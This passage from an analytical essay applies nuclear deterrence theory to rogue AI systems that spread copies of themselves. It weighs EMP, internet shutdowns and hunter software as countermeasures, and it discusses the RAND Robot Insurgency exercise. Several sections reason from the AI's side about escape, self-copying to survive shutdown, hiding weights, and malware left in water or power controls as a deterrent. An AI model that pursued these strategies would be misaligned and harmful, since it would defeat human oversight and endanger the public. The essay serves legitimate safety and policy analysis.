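A nuclear weapon that explodes above the atmosphere sends out gamma rays, which knock electrons out of molecules in the air below. The earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these electrons, and they give off a burst of radio energy lasting less than a millionth of a second. Cables and circuits act as aerials, and the resulting surge can destroy them. A slower effect of the explosion drives currents through long power lines and can damage the electricity grid.

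The pulse reaches everything within sight of the explosion, but it is much stronger in some places than in others. Suppose each explosion produces a field strong enough to disable most unprotected electronics over 100,000 square kilometres, a circle with a radius of about 180 km.

| Area to cover | Explosions if no coverage is wasted | Explosions with the least possible overlap of circles |
|---|---|---|
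| Contiguous United States | 81 | 98 |
| A tenth of the world's land | 149 | 180 |
| All the world's land | 1,490 | 1,800 |

Covering all the world's land with electromagnetic pulses would take about half of the American nuclear stockpile, even if every weapon worked. Most warheads were designed to destroy targets on the ground, and may produce a weaker pulse than a weapon designed to generate one.

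Even within those circles, some copies would survive. Steel and reinforced concrete weaken the pulse, and a metal cabinet weakens it further, so a server in the middle of a large building might be exposed to only a small fraction of the field outside. Military sites protect important equipment with continuous metal shielding and filters on every cable, and an AI system with money could pay for the same protection. A disconnected disk in a drawer would probably survive without any protection.

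There is little direct evidence of how a high-altitude nuclear explosion would affect modern equipment. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon about 400 km above the Pacific. Its electromagnetic pulse put out some street lights in Hawaii, more than 1,400 km away, but most electrical equipment on the islands kept working. Today's chips operate at much lower voltages and may be easier to damage, although computers in shielded rooms would have protection that Hawaii's equipment lacked in 1962.

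The grid might be the more useful target, because most copies would stop running without electricity. Large data centres have diesel generators, often with enough fuel for a day or more, so a short power cut would not stop the machines best suited to running an AI. A long one would, but it would also stop water pumps, refrigeration and hospitals. This would harm people more than the AI, which could be restarted from disk when the power returned.

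Other governments would also have to decide within minutes whether they were seeing the start of an ordinary nuclear war. A hundred missiles climbing towards space could look like one, and a pulse that blinded radars and cut communications is a plausible opening move. The danger of a mistaken response would be greatest with a country that planned, as China may, to fire before incoming warheads arrive. An advance warning might prevent a mistake, but only if the governments receiving it believed it, and the AI might also read it.

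### Shutting down the internet

No organisation can switch off the internet. It consists of tens of thousands of networks, each with its own operator, which exchange information about the addresses they can reach. A government can order the operators on its territory to shut down their networks. Egypt did this during the protests of January 2011, and most Egyptians were offline for about five days. At the time, a handful of companies provided nearly all of the country's connections. A worldwide shutdown would need similar orders in almost every country.

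One country acting alone would have to attack the system that directs internet traffic. Networks largely trust the routes others announce, so a false announcement can spread quickly. In 2008 a Pakistani telecoms company trying to block YouTube inside Pakistan accidentally took it offline across much of the world for about two hours. Operators have since become better at rejecting false routes. An attacker would also be sending its false announcements over the network it was trying to disable, so a successful attack would be harder to continue.

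Cutting undersea cables would separate the continents, but networks within each continent would go on working. Satellites would carry some of the lost traffic.

The effect of an internet shutdown on an AI system depends on how the system is built. A model that runs in pieces on television boxes in different homes would stop at once. Copies that access their model over the internet would too. Most of the Toronto worm's copies might have to work this way outside the laboratory, although those on the same local network as the model could keep running. A complete copy on its own server would lose its income and its contact with other copies, but it could continue any offline work. None of the copies could spread over the internet, which may be the strongest argument for a shutdown.

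The shutdown would then have to last until somebody had removed the copies. If infections disappeared as fast as Mirai did among quarantined customers, clearing two million devices would take about 80 days. This estimate is optimistic because the last devices would belong to the owners who are hardest to reach, and internet providers normally send warnings online, which would not work during a shutdown. Hospitals, banks and food distributors could not easily operate for 80 days without a network.

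Defenders use the internet too. In October 2021 a mistake during maintenance disconnected Facebook from the internet for about six hours. Engineers could not fix the fault remotely, and had trouble getting into the buildings because the security systems relied on the same network. A government that shut down the internet to fight an AI would need to prepare separate communications, paper instructions and spare copies of its software beforehand. Without these, it might have to reconnect before it had dealt with the AI.

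### AI tools that hunt other AI

The remaining option is software that searches for copies of the rogue AI and disables them. It could break into infected machines the same way the rogue system did, or defenders could deliver it through channels they already control. Unlike a nuclear pulse, it might leave the machines usable.

An unknown programmer tried a simple version of this in August 2003, releasing a worm called Welchia to remove another worm, Blaster, which was spreading through a flaw in Windows. Welchia entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted them. But it searched for new machines so aggressively that its traffic clogged networks, including one belonging to the US Navy and Marine Corps, and its author had no way to recall it.

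An AI hunter would face a rogue system that could move to a new hiding place, repair the flaw it had used to get in, or attack the hunter. The break-in experiments suggest that current models could do at least part of the hunter's work. But a machine that the rogue system had repaired would be harder to break into than test machines with planted flaws, and the hunter would often need powerful chips of its own to outperform a strong model.

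Rogue copies would also be hard to identify if the AI had started from an openly published model, because thousands of companies might be running the same weights for harmless purposes. Anyone searching for the rogue copies would have to judge each copy by its behaviour, notes and instructions, and a cautious rogue copy could spend most of its time on ordinary work such as accounting.

If the hunter needs approval from a central server before each deletion, the rogue AI can attack that server or cut the connection. If the hunter can act by itself and copy itself freely, a mistake in its instructions could leave a second system that nobody can recall. A fixed expiry date would help, provided that the hunter's copies kept the date and the rogue AI did not wait for it to pass.

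The safer approach is probably to use existing update systems. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, even though the company withdrew it in less than an hour and a half. A company with similar access could deliver a removal tool just as quickly, as the police did with Emotet. But an error in the tool could cause a similar crash, and many of the computers affected in 2024 had to be repaired by hand. An AI that had taken full control of a machine would presumably turn off the machine's updates, so this method works best on machines the AI has not reached yet.

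Of the three options, the hunter seems the most usable, because officials might agree to release it. A threat to explode a hundred nuclear weapons overhead would be believable only if people already expected something worse. But the hunter would be of little use unless someone had built and tested it before the crisis.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND researchers, including Vermeer, have also tested how officials might react in such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, each with different players. The players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council, with a facilitator as National Security Advisor, and had to agree on advice for the President. The exercise is designed for 10 to 16 players and lasts two hours, with no preparation.

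In the first turn, the United States was under a massive cyberattack that the government was struggling to attribute. By the second turn, set about a week later, investigators had traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that were spreading through digital systems around the world and undermining economies and armed forces. The agents, whose goals were unknown, also controlled physical equipment, including robots, drones, and the control systems for water and power supplies.

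The players considered China, terrorists, a rogue AI and other possible attackers. According to Smith and colleagues, the responses the players favoured in each case were "very different and mutually incompatible". The players therefore put great weight on identifying the attacker quickly.

The responses could conflict. If China had launched the attack, the United States might threaten Chinese interests and cut connections with Chinese networks. If the attackers were instead rogue agents, some would probably be running on Chinese machines, and the United States would need Chinese help to remove them. Retaliating against China first would make that help much less likely. The evidence might also be ambiguous, since an attack by copies of an openly released Chinese model could look like a Chinese government attack even if no Chinese official was involved.

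The week that passed between turns in the exercise now seems realistic. OpenAI took about nine days to find evidence that its agents might have attacked Hugging Face, even though it could search its own records. The government in the exercise had to investigate from outside, and Smith and colleagues note that it would depend on the owners and operators of affected networks for much of its information.

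Once the attackers turned out to be AI agents, the players had no capital to threaten and no leader to call. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far. They wanted the government to develop in advance a way to analyse unfamiliar AI models quickly, infrastructure that could withstand the attack, and a detailed plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, including robots. The players believed the United States had not done the necessary thinking, let alone built the means.

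All three are ways of removing the agents or surviving the attack, and none gives the government much to threaten the agents with. In Schelling's terms, the players asked for brute force and denial. That made sense in this scenario because the agents' motives were unknown. Rapid analysis of the models might uncover those motives, but the players seem to have wanted it mainly to assess the danger, attribute attacks and design countermeasures.

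The exercise cannot show that a real response would fail. Its designers decided that the agents had already spread worldwide, so the players' pessimism about removing them partly reflects that premise. If the agents had still been running on one company's servers, the players would probably have contacted the company. Four short sessions are also a small sample, and RAND presents the games as a way to explore an uncertain problem. The games are more informative about attribution. The players had to choose between responses that would undo one another, and in the first turn they did not know whether there was anyone to retaliate against.

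## How far dispersed AI systems resemble dispersed nuclear forces

Hiding and scattering protect missiles and AI copies in fairly similar ways. Nuclear forces and AI systems differ more in what else an attacker can threaten and how quickly the defender can replace its losses. If the players in Robot Insurgency had faced a nuclear power, for example, they could have threatened its capital, however well it had hidden its missiles.

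Nobody has observed a dispersed AI system under sustained attack, so the right-hand column below is an extrapolation from experiments, botnets and the hardware that current models need.

| Feature | Dispersed nuclear forces | Dispersed AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of a fixed site | Concrete silos, which accurate warheads can now destroy | Large data centres are hard to bury because of their heat; a disk or small server is easy to bury |
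| Number of sites | Usually hundreds at most | Potentially thousands, if each can run alone |
| Movement | Launchers drive and submarines sail | The file can cross the world in hours, but the chips stay put |
| Concealment | Good for quiet submarines, mixed for launchers, poor for silos | Good for small copies, poor for large sites |
| Cost of one more site | A new silo, launcher or submarine | A disk for a stored file; about $30 an hour for ten rented chips to run GLM-5.2 |
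| Time to replace a loss | Probably longer than the war | Hours for a copy if chips are free; months or years for the chips |
| Dependence on support | Orders, crews, fuel and repairs | Chips and electricity, and often networks and money |
| Counting | Owners know their own total, and satellites and treaties help rivals | Outsiders cannot count stored files, and separated copies may not know the total |

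Searchers can limit the hunt for a mobile launcher to the distance it could have driven since it was last seen. A model's file could be on another continent by then, so its last known location doesn't narrow the search. But the file can run only where there are suitable chips, whereas a launcher can stop in a forest clearing. Searchers would therefore do better to watch the chips, much as the US Navy watched the straits that Soviet submarines had to pass through.

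Wohlstetter thought that dispersing bombers favored the attacker, because each new base cost more than the missile that could destroy it. Hiding AI copies may favor the defender instead, because a team of investigators costs far more than the $30 an hour it takes to rent hardware for a copy. Nearly all of the attacker's cost is in finding the copy, since stopping a rented one may take only a call to the rental company.

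The Cold War rivals also wanted to let each other count their launchers, which is why the designers of the MX shelters planned openings in the roofs. An AI system could not easily offer the same reassurance, because revealing ten copies would not prove that there was no eleventh on a disk somewhere.

### Cities as hostages

Schelling argues that for most of history, an army had to win before it could do the most harm to the enemy's people. In the First World War, the Germans could not reach most French civilians without first breaking through the Allied lines. With nuclear weapons, each superpower could destroy the other's cities without first defeating its army.

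A threat to destroy a city works only while the city is standing. In June 1962 the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed that even in a nuclear war the United States should aim mainly at the enemy's forces and spare its cities, to give the enemy the strongest possible reason to spare American ones. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960), Schelling compares a standoff between two retaliatory forces to an exchange of hostages. He thinks weapons that can hit cities but not missiles may be more stabilising, because they tempt neither side to strike first.

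Mutual deterrence therefore needs hidden missiles, which make retaliation possible, and exposed cities, which make it painful. Shelters can protect people to some extent. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons might kill half the population of an unprotected city of 900,000. The attacker would need about 60 if the inhabitants had strong blast shelters, and perhaps over a thousand if the shelters were in deep rock. But people cannot stay in shelters forever, and the city above them would still be in ruins.

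Schelling also describes opponents who could hide themselves but not their homes. When tribesmen escaped into the bush, colonial armies burned their villages. In 1868 the American general Philip Sheridan decided to attack the Cheyenne in their winter camps, when they could not move their villages. Schelling calls such campaigns punitive attacks on people rather than military engagements. They were brutal, and they worked even against fighters who could hide, because those fighters had homes and families to lose.

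A dispersed AI may have no equivalent of a civilian settlement. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that future AIs with roughly human power and goals that conflict with those of humans may have no civilians, cities or territory. Humans would still have all of these, so the two sides would have no comparable targets to spare.

He represents the choice between limited and total war with these payoffs, in which the first number in each cell goes to the AIs:

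| | Humans limit the war | Humans wage total war |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs limit the war** | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| **AIs wage total war** | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Both sides do best if both hold back, but with these numbers, holding back is a side's better choice only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies can base that expectation on things they both have, such as cities, borders and prisoners. Humans could not reciprocate in kind if an AI system spared their cities, because the system would have no cities of its own.

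Goldstein's argument would apply even to an AI in a single building. Together with Schelling's account, it suggests that a dispersed AI has two separate protections. An attacker cannot reliably destroy its copies, just as it cannot reliably destroy a nuclear power's dispersed forces. The attacker may also find nothing else to threaten, a protection that a nuclear power lacks.

Goldstein suggests that humans could create a target for retaliation by giving AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. He also borrows the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of a "price list", in which humans would publish which computing cluster they would destroy if an AI destroyed a given city. This threat might deter a system that needed the cluster, but one with enough chips elsewhere could treat the cluster as disposable. Goldstein also notes that data centres may be inside human cities, so carrying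 out the threat could kill many people.

### What a dependent AI could lose

An AI system that needs a large data centre has something valuable that humans can threaten to destroy, much as a nuclear state has cities. But McNamara could propose attacking missiles while sparing cities, whereas a data centre may be both the hostage and the weapon. Humans can maintain the threat only by leaving the site running, which leaves a dangerous system with its computing power.

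An owner who controls the site can remove chips gradually and restore them if the system complies. Schelling describes a similar hold in unarmed combat, which hurts the captive only when he stops cooperating. The owner's threat would be quite strong, but it depends on control that the owner loses when the system is dispersed.

*Lessons from the Cold War*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether AI's need for humans could deter a catastrophic conflict. Humans build and run the data centres and power grids that AI systems depend on, so if humans suddenly vanished, today's systems would eventually stop too. The essay accepts that this protection could disappear once AI systems controlled infrastructure and robots.

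As long as an AI depends on people, it has a reason not to exterminate them, but much less reason not to rob or threaten them. Schelling observes that brute force can accomplish only what requires no collaboration. A system that needs engineers to run a power station cannot get their help by killing them, but it might by threatening their cities, so its dependence could also expose people to blackmail. Humans would find it harder to threaten to cut off the power, because doing so would hurt them as well.

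A government has better leverage over a system with human customers. The government could order those customers to stop paying the system, without having to locate any of its machines, and let them resume if the system complied. The system's best defence would be to find new customers under another name.

Losing one copy would barely affect Shulman's superorganism. Schelling's account of the bombing of London in 1940 offers a human parallel. The bombs terrified people, but for Churchill they were mainly a cause of inefficiency, and a few casualties were not going to change his decisions.

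The least dispersed AIs are the easiest to deter. A commercial system may depend on large sites, a public grid and paying customers. Copies on hijacked machines also need electricity, but a government can cut it off only by cutting off power to the machines' owners too.

### Replacing losses from one file

During a nuclear war, neither side could replace the missiles it fired or lost, because the war would probably be over before a factory could build more. If an attack on 100 silos left 14 missiles, the defender would have to retaliate with those 14.

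Suppose instead that 14 copies of GLM-5.2 survive from an original 100. At one gigabit per second, each could send the weights to one new location in about 1 hour 40 minutes, so three rounds of doubling would bring the total to 112 in about five hours. Starting from a single file, ten rounds would produce 1,024 copies in about 17 hours. This ignores setup time and assumes that more than 10,000 suitable chips are available, which is the hardest requirement to meet.

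Schelling's closest equivalent to a dispersed AI system is a disarmed country that can rearm. Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it can win* (2026), a blog post, reproduces his discussion of this case from a later passage of *Arms and Influence*. Almost none of the munitions that American forces would use in the Second World War existed in September 1939, which delayed American participation but did not prevent it. He writes that a nation can rearm unless the enemy destroys its capacity to do so at the outset and keeps it destroyed.

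He also imagines a world in which neither side has nuclear weapons but both know how to make them. The side that could build a few dozen megatons first would expect to dominate the other, so the factories would become the main targets, "like the king in chess". Similarly, the number of copies of a dispersed AI running when a war starts matters less than how quickly the system can start more.

A single forgotten disk could preserve an AI system's weights, so a campaign to stop the system from recovering would have to focus on the chips needed to run it, and continue for as long as anyone might still have a copy.

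### Surviving without the power to act

A missile that survives an attack has its own fuel, guidance and warhead, while a saved model file needs someone or something else to run it. Once one file has survived, more copies add little to the system's strength. If the system can use only 20 suitable chips, it can run two copies of GLM-5.2, whether one disk survives or a thousand.

An AI model stored on a disk clears only the first two of Wohlstetter's six hurdles for a retaliatory force, because it costs almost nothing to keep in peacetime and can easily survive an attack. It cannot decide to retaliate, so a person or a running program has to start it. The model must then reach its targets, get past defenders who are already looking for it, and do enough damage to matter.

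A missile force that could survive but not strike back would be useless to its owner. But waiting on a disk for ten years might be a good outcome for an AI with a distant goal. Humans and the AI might then be unable to deter each other, and would be left fighting over computer chips.

The system could try to prepare its retaliation in advance, for example by hiding ordinary malware in power or water controls and setting it to act if the system stopped sending a signal. Malware needs no AI chips, so a system that survived without them would keep some ability to retaliate. But the malware could fail without warning when someone repaired or replaced the equipment, and the system would have to reveal enough about it to make the threat believable.

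If the system had to rebuild, its war on humans would probably be slow. Schelling thinks that if countries could drop nuclear bombs only once a day, nuclear war would resemble guerrilla warfare on a massive scale. A recovering AI might likewise cause damage over months, as it gained access to more chips. Both sides would then have time to bargain, unlike in a nuclear war lasting a few hours, but the system would also have time to spread further.

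### Striking early and spreading early

Forces that can survive an attack make it safer for both sides to wait. In Isegoria's extracts, Schelling describes the American bombers of the late 1950s, which were concentrated on a small number of airfields. Weapons this vulnerable give an enemy a reason to attack, and in a crisis they could also lead their own government to attack first. If neither side has to strike first to keep its weapons from being destroyed, both can follow the rule "When in doubt, wait."

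Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) examines whether two rational players could reason themselves into war because each fears that the other will attack out of fear. This fear might increase a small initial chance of attack through what he calls a "multiplier" effect.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the basic argument into a formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can retaliate, and D the damage the attacker suffers if it fails. Leaving out a fixed cost, the strike breaks even when the prize for success is worth

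D × (1 − π) / π

The prize has to be worth at least a ninth of D if π is 90%, and at least nine times D if π is 10%.

*The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition) also points out that concern about surprise attack can favor larger missile forces, contrary to the usual case for limiting them. Suppose a country needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker needs 200 to reduce that force to 100. If it has 400, the attacker needs 800, and if it has 800, the attacker needs 2,400.

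None of these works applies this reasoning to AI copies, but it seems to apply fairly directly. In the copy-survival model, going from one copy to fifty cuts the attacker's chance of complete success from 90% to about 0.5%, which raises the prize needed to justify an attack from a ninth of D to roughly 200 times D. The damage D may also grow, since more copies can do more harm. Humans who expect a conflict therefore have reason to attack before the system spreads, and a system that expects an attack has reason to spread before it happens.

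Goldstein's account of power shifts supports the same conclusion. When one side is gaining strength, the other may prefer to fight while it can still win, as Israel did when it attacked an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. He applies this to AIs that become more capable through added computing power, sudden jumps in ability or self-improvement. Copying would also create this problem.

Suppose again that a war would destroy 20% of everything at stake and the winner would take the rest. Humans have a 90% chance of winning now, while the AI system runs at one site, but only 40% next month, once it has spread. If humans fight now, they can expect 72% of the original stakes on average. Next month the system could expect 48% from fighting, so it would accept no less in a settlement, and humans could get at most 52%. Humans would therefore do better to attack now unless the system could credibly promise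 not to spread.

A promise not to spread is hard for either side to accept. Goldstein argues that agreeing to an off-switch shifts power, because it makes the AI weaker in every later negotiation. Agreeing not to spread would weaken the AI in the same way. Humans could not confirm that the system had kept its promise, since any inspection might miss a hidden copy.

The danger of nuclear war falls once both sides have forces that can survive a first strike. An AI system that had spread widely would also have less reason to strike out of fear, but humans would still have exposed cities and no good way to retaliate. The danger might therefore end for the AI but continue for humans, who would have no reason to let the system spread widely enough to be safe.

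Precautions could also look like preparations for attack. Schelling says that in 1914 a country got ready for war by taking the same steps it would take to launch one. An AI that made backups to protect its work would similarly look as if it were preparing to resist control. Humans who disconnected hospitals and power stations from the internet would make themselves safer but also signal that they might be about to act. Schelling saw this problem in civil defence, since moving people into shelters could warn the enemy of an attack.

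Wohlstetter describes the American procedure of sending bombers off with orders to return unless they received confirmation, and notes that a missile cannot be called back. Copying is closer to launching a missile, because a system could claim to have deleted its extra copies but could not prove it. A data centre with a 100-gigabit-per-second connection could send out the weights of GLM-5.2 in about a minute, far less than an intercontinental missile's flight time, so anyone planning to bomb the site would have to cut its network connections first.

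An AI might learn about the human incentive from its training data. Generous and colleagues point out that developers already train models on public discussions of how to counter them, and they recommend tighter secrecy and having dedicated teams and resources in place before an AI gets out of control. Prepared teams could reduce the pressure to attack on weak evidence if they could still stop the system after waiting to learn more.

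Spreading early is risky for the AI too. Suppose it cares only about surviving, and humans will certainly shut it down if they catch it trying to spread. It should then try only if the chance of getting caught is lower than the chance of a shutdown if it stays where it is. Spreading becomes less attractive if monitoring improves or if humans have a record of not deleting systems that behave well.

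An AI system can survive as stored weights without having the chips it needs to act, so humans could promise to store a well-behaved system's weights instead of deleting them. This could remove much of the reason to escape for a system that mainly feared permanent deletion. It would do little to satisfy one that wanted to act immediately or doubted that humans would ever restart it.

The pressure to act early is least dangerous when the owner still controls every copy. The owner can switch the system off, investigate, and switch it back on if the alarm was false, usually with some lost work and angry customers. If the system belongs to another country, acting early could mean sabotaging or bombing that country's data centres, as in the MAIM policy of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). A mistake would be much harder to undo, and the country under attack could have nuclear weapons.
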